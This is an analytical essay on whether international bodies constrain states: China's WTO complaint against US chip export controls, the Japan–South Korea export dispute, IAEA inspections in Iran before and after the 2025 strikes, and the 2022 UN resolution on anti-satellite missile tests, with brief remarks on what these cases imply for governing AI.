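The United States lost five cases in December 2022. On 9 December, panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and found that a worldwide glut of the metals did not amount to an emergency in international relations. China filed its chip complaint three days later, with fresh reason to think that a panel would review an American security claim. On 21 December, another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as coming from China. It took an emergency to mean a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations. Washington did not accept that panels could review its security claims, and Monicken (2023), in *U.S., Korea resolve washers case at WTO*, describes it still objecting to the Hong Kong ruling at length the following April.

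The American defence of chip controls would look weak if it depended on an emergency. A panel would look for a near-breakdown in relations, but the two governments' leaders hold summits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported hand-holding and a brief hug at their meeting in November 2026. The clause on military supply is more promising, since it includes goods that reach a military establishment indirectly and armies can use the same chips as civilian companies. China would reply that most of the buyers are civilian. None of the rulings above was decided on that clause, so it's hard to predict who would win. Jaffe considers the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call", although many people have long assumed that export controls are lawful.

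### Appealing to a body with no members

If China asked for a panel and won, the WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, would adopt the panel's report unless they all agreed to reject it or one of the parties appealed. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so any participating state can block an appointment. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017. By December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

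A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and wait indefinitely. While the appeal is pending, WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report, so the loser has no duty to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* counted 25 disputes in this position at the end of 2022. In January 2023, the United States also appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings.

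In September 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for the hundredth time, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) puts the count at 102 by 24 November, with 132 members backing the proposal to fill the vacancies. The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations to which members had never agreed, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined them, so the arrangement does not cover appeals in DS615.

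Governments still bring complaints, even against the United States. At the same meeting in November, Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs, and the United States objected, which the rules allow it to do once. China and Türkiye asked members to delay considering a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while they kept looking for a solution. That suggests a report can give two governments something to negotiate about even when the loser could block its adoption by appealing.

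Why China stopped at consultations is a matter of inference. If China won, the United States would probably appeal, and the ruling would have no effect because the appeal would go unheard. If China lost, the American controls would have the WTO's approval. A ruling that narrowed the security exception would also limit China's own export controls. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that China has strengthened these controls since 2020 and used them to retaliate, mainly against the United States.

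### Japan and South Korea

Another dispute over chips did end in a settlement. In July 2019 Japan began requiring exporters to get individual licences, instead of general ones, to send South Korea three materials needed for chips and displays. In August it removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations. Lee (2023) reports in *Seoul withdraws WTO suit about Japan's export curb* that Japan made about 90% of two of the materials, fluorinated polyimide and photoresist, and about 70% of the third, hydrogen fluoride.

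Asia Economy's *Japan's Export Restrictions WTO Dispute Rekindled... Government Requests Panel Establishment* describes the licensing change as retaliation for a South Korean Supreme Court ruling on compensation for forced labour under Japanese colonial rule. Japan denied this and said it had concerns about South Korea's export controls.

Seoul took the dispute to the WTO in September 2019, as case DS590, and removed Japan from its own list of trusted partners the same month. It suspended the complaint in November when Japan agreed to talks, then revived it in June 2020 after the talks failed. Washington took Japan's side, as Monicken (2020) reports in *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's use of national security exception*, and later used the same argument against China. WTO members set up a panel in July 2020, but it never ruled.

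The dispute ended quickly in March 2023. South Korea's government proposed that Korean companies should compensate the forced labourers. On the same day, according to Inquirer Business' *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan’s export curbs*, the two trade ministries announced talks on restoring the pre-July 2019 controls, and South Korea halted the WTO process. Ten days later, Japan agreed to lift the restrictions on the three materials and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint. The Korea Times' *Korea withdraws WTO complaint about Japan's export curb* (2023) dates the agreement to the day of the leaders' summit in Tokyo.

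The timing suggests that the WTO did not cause this settlement. The panel had existed for more than two and a half years without Japan changing its position. In the meantime, South Korea had elected President Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted better relations with Tokyo and whose compensation plan dealt with the quarrel behind the controls. Japan's leverage was also shrinking. Asia Economy reports that Japan's share of South Korea's semiconductor-sector imports fell from 34.4% in 2018 to 24.9% in 2022.

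South Korea's WTO complaint about Japan's restrictions was still of some use. Seoul paused it twice to get talks started and withdrew it when Japan lifted the restrictions, so both governments seem to have treated it as having some value in the negotiations. But the prospect of a ruling put less pressure on Japan to concede, because Japan could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had no members. The two governments would probably have settled in 2023 without the WTO, but Seoul would have had one fewer concession to offer.

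The American controls would be harder to negotiate away than Japan's. Japan apparently used its controls as leverage in a separate dispute and could drop them once that dispute eased. The American controls are meant to keep China from getting the chips.

### Later controls on both sides

The table sets the main export controls beside the steps in DS615.

| Date | United States | China | DS615 |
|---|---|---|---|
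| Oct 2022 – Feb 2023 | Issues the first broad chip rule | | China requests consultations, then revises the request |
| Jul 2023 | | Announces licensing for gallium and germanium | |
| Sep – Oct 2023 | Extends the chip rule | | China adds to the complaint |
| Dec 2024 – Jan 2025 | Tightens controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | China adds to the complaint again |
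| Apr 2025 | | Requires licences for some rare earths | |
| Sep – Oct 2025 | Extends its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Greatly widens the rare-earth controls | |
| Nov 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the wider rare-earth controls and the metals ban | |
| Jan 2026 | Eases licensing for some chips | | |
| Nov 2026 | Restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Extends its suspensions | |

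In late 2025, the American affiliates rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China replied within two weeks with controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Its new rules covered some foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese material, much as the American rules cover chips made abroad. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both sides backed down. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. China's rare-earth controls helped get an American export control suspended in about a month, while DS615 had not led to a suspension in almost three years.

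Washington then relaxed part of its chip policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China chips in the same class as Nvidia's H200.

The pauses lasted into the following winter, mostly through short extensions. In November 2026, China extended the suspension of its wider controls by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Washington extended its own suspension of the affiliates rule. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, connects these steps to a video call between senior officials the previous Friday. The truce did not stop other controls. In August, China tightened controls on exports of drone parts and technology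 to the United States in response to measures by two American agencies. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) carried the commerce ministry's defence of China's controls. In October, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*, the ministry added 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list that requires registration before export.

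A week after the November extensions, the Bureau released a rule aimed at data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. The new rule regulates the renting indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to anyone, anywhere, when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China.

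The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the chips' calculation speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers they handle. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, reach that threshold, so even a modest AI data centre can exceed it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned operations there. All five countries are WTO members and may now have grievances of their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as closing a way around existing controls.

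China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked Washington to return to consultation, according to its statement in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned the WTO in its response, and neither government appears to have gone back to the WTO over the rule. Washington had not taken China's rare-earth controls to the WTO in 2025 either.

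Beijing held back, however, extending its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony restrictions about a week after the American rule. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. So the truce and China's own political calendar restrained it.

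### Whether the complaint helped

Defenders of the WTO can point to the first months of the dispute, when the complaint let Beijing respond to a severe measure publicly and lawfully without retaliating immediately. Inquirer Business' *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022) reports that China's commerce ministry called the complaint "a necessary way to address our concerns". China first took clear action against an American chip company in May 2023, when it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying from the memory maker Micron, and it announced the gallium and germanium controls in July. The complaint was therefore China's main formal response for about five months. It is less clear whether the complaint delayed retaliation, since Beijing may have needed those months to decide what would hurt the United States more than China.

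China's filing also put precise claims on record and obliged the United States to state in writing that it alone judges its security needs. That could help China win over other governments, but only Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations. When China complained in 2024 about American subsidies for clean energy, two dozen members joined as third parties, according to USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*. The two counts are not fully comparable, because third parties join once there is a panel, and a panel on chips might have drawn more members.

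The WTO also brought out little new information. At a meeting of its Council for Trade in Goods in April 2023, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands whether they had secretly agreed to restrict chip exports. Kanth reports that the American delegation said only that the council was the wrong place to discuss security. Japan and the European Union defended their own export controls as lawful, and China did not get the text of any agreement.

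There is almost no evidence that the complaint changed American policy. Washington extended the controls in 2023 and 2024 while the case was open. It suspended the affiliates rule under pressure from Chinese rare-earth controls, and nothing suggests that it eased licensing for some chips in 2026 because it feared a WTO panel. Without the WTO, the United States would almost certainly have issued the same rules. If the complaint affected unilateral action at all, it probably delayed China's reply by a few months.

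An earlier case over rare earths shows that WTO rulings can change export controls. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged Chinese export limits on rare earths and two other metals. China did not invoke the security exception. The Appellate Body ruled against China in 2014, and China removed its export quotas in 2015. When China restricted rare earths again in 2025, it gave national security as a reason, and by then the Appellate Body had no members, so it could not hear appeals. A government can now protect an export restriction from the WTO fairly easily by describing it as a security measure and, if the government still loses, by appealing the ruling.

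Some trade lawyers have therefore proposed that panels stop judging security claims and that a state harmed by a security measure be free to withdraw trade benefits of equal value immediately. This would accept that powerful states will not let judges rule on their security, while limiting retaliation. China's 2025 controls had no such limit and threatened car and weapons factories in countries outside the dispute. However, equal value is hard to define for AI chips, because the lost trade is measured by their price, while the United States withholds them and China wants them for what they might add to a country's power.

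## Nuclear inspections in Iran and the strikes of 2025

The International Atomic Energy Agency, unlike the WTO, has its own inspectors, and people who want an international body for AI often propose copying it. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea the following month. Iran is a hard test of this model. For several years inspectors had wider access there than the agency normally gets, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the plants they had been inspecting.

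Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to both spread civilian nuclear technology and police it. Iran got its first reactor from the United States in 1967 under the "Atoms for Peace" programme, according to Gulf News' *Timeline traces rise of crisis, collapse of deal*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which means they declare their nuclear material to the agency and its inspectors check it. Iran is a party to the treaty, but Israel is not. The agency's staff report to a Board of Governors of 35 countries.

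### What inspectors could check under the 2015 deal

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, a process called enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Most of the enrichment work is done at the lower levels, so a country with a stock at 60% has little work left to reach 90%.

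On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) endorsed the deal and contains its full text. The table compares the main limits with the state of the programme ten years later, as reported in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated two weeks before the bombing. A cascade is a group of linked centrifuges.

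| | Limit in the deal | Duration | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of gas, or 202.8 kg of uranium | 15 years | 9,247.6 kg of uranium |
| Main plant at Natanz | 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, in at most 30 cascades | 10 years | 82 cascades running, over half of them newer types |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years | Making over 34 kg of 60% uranium a month |

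IAEA inspectors could enter the Natanz buildings daily on request. Instruments measured the enrichment level while the plant ran, and electronic seals showed whether anyone had opened them. The deal also let the agency track all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and count its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. To run a secret plant, Iran would have had to get both uranium and centrifuges past these checks. The IAEA puts the cost of its work under the deal at €10.4 million a year.

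The deal set a timetable for access to sites that Iran had not declared. If the agency suspected such a site, it first gave Iran its reasons and asked for an explanation. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. If they had not reached a solution within 14 days of the request, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The commission needed only five votes, so the United States, the EU and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The procedure took at most 24 days from the request for access, but the exchange before the request had no deadline.

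Sanctions could also return without the usual risk of a veto, through a mechanism known as snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran, because blocking that resolution would help restore the sanctions. Iran declared in advance that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal.

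### From compliance to breach

Inspectors began checking the deal's limits on 16 January 2016, and the agency found in its quarterly reports that Iran stayed within them, apart from two small excesses of heavy water that Iran soon corrected. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring American sanctions. He objected that parts of the deal would expire and that it did not cover missiles, and he cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse as proof that Iran had lied about its past nuclear work.

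Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began dropping them one at a time on 8 May 2019. In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, was killed in a roadside attack that Iran blamed on Israel. Within days, parliament passed a law requiring the government to cut back inspections, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal altogether. In April an explosion damaged Natanz, and Iran began enriching to 60% the same week. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed for the deal.

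Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, and they measured the most dangerous material well. By May 2025 they had verified all the uranium gas enriched to 60% that Iran had produced at Fordow since November 2022. They knew much less about the centrifuges. The IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about how many Iran had made, leaving a gap in its records that later visits could not fill. Iran could therefore have been equipping an undeclared plant.

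On 17 May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, almost 50% more than in February. Britain, France and Germany (E3, 2025) told the Security Council that this was more than nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's measure of roughly how much a country needs for one bomb.

### The finding and the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted in favour, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*).

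The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), rests mostly on Iran's past failure to declare nuclear material or activities at three places, as part of a programme that ran until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran stored material or contaminated equipment until 2018 and then moved it. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles there, which Iran never credibly explained. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. However, it put off its formal report to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks between Washington and Tehran, which had begun on 12 April, according to The Iran Primer.

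Iran called the vote political and ordered a new enrichment plant, according to Iran International. It declared a plant at Isfahan to the agency the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. The visit never took place because Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 22 June American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

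### What happened to the inspections

Iran suspended cooperation in July and the inspectors left. On 28 August the three European governments triggered snapback, seven weeks before the Council's resolution was due to expire. The Council voted in September not to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned on 28 September. Russia and China rejected this as invalid. According to a United Nations (2025) summary, Russia's ambassador had already argued in June that the Europeans had no grounds for snapback because nobody had first used the deal's own dispute procedure.

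Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections. In November the agency's Board passed a resolution urging Iran to comply and account for its uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Because of the resolution, the agency lost a route back to the bombed sites, although Iran might have found another reason to keep it out.

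Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet in Geneva on 26 February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026). Two days later, a second war began when the United States and Israel struck again and killed Iran's supreme leader. On 10 June the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to press Iran again for access. Its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), treats the restored Security Council resolutions as binding.

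Later that month Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the war, with 60 days to negotiate the remaining issues. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, as the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported. Within days Iran ruled out inspections of the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). American forces resumed strikes in July, citing Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August with the talks stalled, as Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) describes.

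By November 2026 the agency had gone almost 18 months without checking the highly enriched uranium, though its guidelines say inspectors should do so every month. Its last estimate was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Before the strikes, American officials could read much of that information in the agency's quarterly reports.

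The United States and the three European governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), from Iranian state media. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said inspectors could not return until the agency condemned the attacks. Iran's statements are partly bargaining, but the worry behind them is reasonable. Iran had declared the plants that Israel and the United States bombed, and a government that expects another attack has a reason not to say where its uranium is.

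### Whether inspection delayed an attack

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister until 2013, later said that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran in 2010, 2011 and 2012, well before the deal, but that doubtful generals, reluctant ministers and a planned exercise with American troops had stopped them. In those years the United States and Israel also reportedly sabotaged Natanz with a computer worm, Stuxnet, and assassins killed several Iranian scientists. Apart from the theft of the documents in January 2018, the known attacks largely stopped between the interim agreement of November 2013 and the American withdrawal, then resumed in 2020. This suggests that the deal held off unilateral action while all the parties kept to it.

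The later years fit less well, because Israel waited more than four years to attack after Iran ended the deal's inspections, although Iran was enriching to 60% for nearly all of that time. If inspection had been the main restraint, an attack in 2021 or 2022 would have been more likely. By 2025 the military position had changed. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had helped to deter an attack, and had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024. The United States was also willing to join an attack.

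The effect of the inspections is hard to separate from that of the limits. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. By 2024 they put it at one or two weeks. A procedure that takes 24 days to open a suspect site is quick enough when Iran needs a year but too slow when it needs two weeks, even if the inspectors are just as good. The deal as a whole probably delayed an attack for some years, but there is little sign that inspections without the limits delayed one for long.

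### Whether the finding gave cover

Netanyahu said on the day of the attack that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned to strike in April 2025. Israeli agents had also smuggled drones into Iran beforehand, which must have taken months. The Board's vote therefore did not cause the decision. The vote's timing also has other explanations. The Board meets every quarter, and the European governments wanted to put pressure on Iran before they lost the power to restore sanctions in October. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and that deadline ran out on 12 June.

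The vote may still have made the attack easier to defend. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of preparing the ground for it. But the finding was a weak justification. Most of it concerned work that had ended two decades earlier, and within a week of the attack Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. The size of the stockpile was a better argument for Israel, which could have quoted it from the agency's earlier reports without a vote. Israel would very probably have attacked in June, or soon after, even if the Board had found nothing.

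In Iraq the inspectors reached the opposite conclusion, but it did not prevent an invasion. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong", and the invasion began within the week. Cheney had some reason to distrust the inspectors, because the agency had missed a large secret programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. But this time the agency was right. American investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no active programme.

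### Whether the fault lay in the US withdrawal

The dates support this reading more than the others. Iran stayed within the limits for more than three years, including a year after the United States left the deal. Its stockpile then grew to about 46 times what the deal allowed. Inspectors reported each breach at a declared plant. In 2018 the United States could have used a dispute procedure or snapback, but it used neither. When it tried to trigger snapback in 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States was no longer a participant in the deal.

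The withdrawal also weakened the inspection system. The commission needed five votes to advise Iran on opening a suspect site, and without the Americans the European side had only four. Inspectors also couldn't address Iran's complaint that it was keeping to the limits without getting the trade it had been promised, because they checked only Iran's side of the bargain. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, since accurate information about one party cannot make the other keep its word.

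Iran contributed to the failure by choosing to enrich uranium to 60%, a level with almost no civilian use, when it could have answered American sanctions with a smaller breach. Inspectors also missed the items at Turquzabad, which sat there for more than two years while the deal was in full operation, and went to the site only after Netanyahu had named it in a speech at the UN. The centrifuge limits would have ended after ten years, and Israel, which never signed the deal, had opposed it from the start. A surviving deal might therefore have postponed the confrontation into the 2030s without removing its cause. Even so, Iran's stock in 2025 would have been a few hundred kilograms of low-enriched uranium under daily inspection, and Israel would have had much more trouble persuading Washington to join an attack.

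Bombing has not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme either. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, accepts in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* that the strikes set the programme back but argues that force cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb, a view the missing uranium supports.

### Why uranium is easier to measure than AI

Uranium can't be copied, and whatever enters a plant has to come out as product or waste or stay in the pipes, so inspectors can weigh the cylinders and check whether the amounts add up. A small sample gives the enrichment level as a single number, and governments have agreed for decades on roughly which levels are dangerous. The agency could therefore report the 60% stock to a tenth of a kilogram, although its total for all enriched uranium relied partly on Iran's estimates. Enrichment also needs machines that have few other uses,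 and it leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, as they did at Turquzabad.

AI chips share some of these advantages, since they are physical objects that an inspector could count, and few companies can make the best ones. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or run an ordinary online service, and the two look much alike from outside the building. A trained model is a file that someone can copy to another country in minutes without removing the original. Researchers have proposed ways to check training runs, but none has been in use for decades, as nuclear accounting has. A lasting limit would also be harder to set. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1945, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a compute limit that was strict when governments signed it could be loose a few years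 later even if every member obeyed it.

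## The UN resolution against anti-satellite missile tests

When a missile destroys a satellite, other governments can see the fragments from their own territory, whereas inspectors had to enter Iran's plants to learn what was happening inside them. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to commit not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but it created no inspectorate and no penalties. No state appears to have carried out such a test since, though states had several reasons to hold back that had nothing to do with the UN.

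### What the tests leave in orbit

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile launched from Earth that hits a satellite without going into orbit itself. The collision breaks the satellite up. Governments have tested these missiles by shooting down their own satellites, most recently in the four tests below.

| Date | Country | Approximate height | Trackable pieces of debris |
|---|---|---|---|
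| January 2007 | China | 865 km | Over 3,500 |
| February 2008 | United States | 250 km | About 175 |
| March 2019 | India | 280 km | About 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | 480 km | Over 1,500 |

The debris figures for China, the United States and Russia come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. Fragments from lower tests fall sooner because the thin air a few hundred kilometres up slows them. India's were gone within about three years, while many of China's will stay up for decades. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all four countries' tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

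Fragments from an anti-satellite test threaten every country's satellites, including those of the country that conducted it. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris posed no threat.

### The pledge and the vote

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and asked for nothing in return. The pledge was a response to the Russian test. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi 2023), a study based on official statements and interviews, quotes an official at the US National Security Council as saying that the test "really spurred us to action".

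Canada made the same promise in May. Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) reported that nine countries had copied the pledge by December. By October 2023, 37 countries had made it, including the United States and all 27 members of the European Union.

Washington also took the idea to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 77/41, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, on 7 December 2022. In it, the Assembly calls on all states to commit not to conduct such tests, describes this as an urgent first measure, and asks states to keep working on further ones. The Assembly's voting record shows 155 states in favour, 9 against, 9 abstaining and 20 not voting.

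Far more countries voted for the resolution than made the pledge. An Assembly vote requires little of a government, and the Assembly has passed texts on autonomous weapons by similar margins. A South African interviewee told Sooi that a pledge needs technical and legal advice that many developing countries lack. An interviewee from the Philippines thought that the countries with the missiles should pledge first. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States had pledged by October 2023. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

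Some of the other pledges may still matter. Japan has the SM-3, the interceptor that the US Navy used to destroy a satellite in 2008. Japan's pledge rules out the kind of test India used in 2019 to show that it had joined the leading space powers.

### Why Russia and China voted no

Russia argued that the resolution would leave some states with a sword while denying others a shield. Countries that had already tested would keep a proven weapon, while the rest could never test their own. Iran had reason to make this complaint, but Russia and China had less, since both had already destroyed satellites.

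Russia and China also objected that the resolution covered only testing and left states free to develop, produce, deploy and use the weapons. They wanted a binding treaty and had already drafted one against placing weapons in space. France pointed out that their draft did not deal with threats such as missiles fired from the ground, which both countries had tested.

A Chinese expert gave Sooi a simpler reason, which is that a government under severe threat could test a missile to show its resolve, so the option deters even if it is never used. A Russian expert said that Moscow voted no partly because its adversaries were promoting the resolution. In a joint statement, Russia, China and five other countries still called the proposed commitment "a step in the right direction", though an insufficient one.

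The Assembly's disarmament committee approved both approaches on 1 November 2022. The American text passed by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. The same afternoon, a Russian text against being the first to place weapons in space passed by 123 to 50, with the United States voting against it (UN General Assembly First Committee, 2022). Many countries voted for both, so each rival could say that most of the world agreed with it.

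### Why a few quiet years prove little

The Federation of American Scientists' August 2026 essay mentions no test later than the one in November 2021. China tested a space weapon in late October 2026, but the weapon fired from orbit, and ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) reports that the test left no dangerous debris field. The world has therefore gone about five years without a destructive test of a ground-launched missile, including four since the resolution.

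These tests were already rare before the American pledge in April 2022. States had carried out four since January 2007, a little over 15 years, or 0.26 a year. At that rate, about 1.2 tests would be expected in the 4.6 years from the pledge to December 2026. If tests occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of none is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The absence of tests in this period would therefore not be very surprising even if the pledge and the resolution had changed nothing.

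The result depends on which tests go into the rate.

| Basis for the rate | Tests expected, April 2022 to December 2026 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| All four tests, counting from 2007 | 1.2 | 30% |
| The same period without the United States | 0.9 | 40% |
| All four tests, counting from 1985 | 0.5 | 60% |

The second row covers the three countries that did not pledge, whose behaviour the resolution most needed to change. The third row starts just after an American test in 1985, because no country destroyed a satellite with an anti-satellite missile for the next 21 years. States also went 11 years without a test between 2008 and 2019, when there was no resolution to restrain them.

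The years without a test are still weak evidence in the resolution's favour. If someone in 2022 thought the pledge and resolution were equally likely to end the tests entirely or to have no effect, then using the first row, that person should now put the chance that they ended the tests at about 77%. If the choice was between halving the rate of tests and having no effect, the chance that they halved it rises from 50% to only 65%. The period without tests would have to last more than 11 years, until 2033, for the chance of it happening by luck alone to fall to 5%. The model is crude, since governments decide when to test and may react to each other.

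### Other reasons for restraint

The four countries had little need for more tests. Satellites follow predictable paths, which makes them easier to hit than incoming warheads, so a country can check its weapon with missile-defence tests and simulations. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that the United States would have made its pledge if it had not been confident that it could disrupt enemy satellites. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states readily accept limits on things they did not plan to do. But Russia tested its new missile in 2021 even though the Soviet Union had destroyed satellites by another method decades earlier. Secure World Foundation notes reports that China may also have a new interceptor, which could give it a reason to test again.

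Governments also worried about debris before the resolution. The United States in 2008 and India in 2019 chose targets low enough for most fragments to fall quickly. A Western official told Sooi that a test would now do more harm than it would have ten years earlier because there are so many more satellites. China has had astronauts on its own space station since 2021, so it has more to lose from debris. But Russia accepted the danger to its own cosmonauts when it tested a missile that year, so concern about debris does not restrain every government.

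Russia has not shot down any of the Western satellites that Ukraine's army relies on, though Russian officials have said that commercial satellites might become legitimate targets. This restraint is weak evidence that the norm works, because the resolution concerns tests, and no state had ever used an anti-satellite missile against another state's satellite even before 2022. A government that did so would also risk retaliation in a much wider war.

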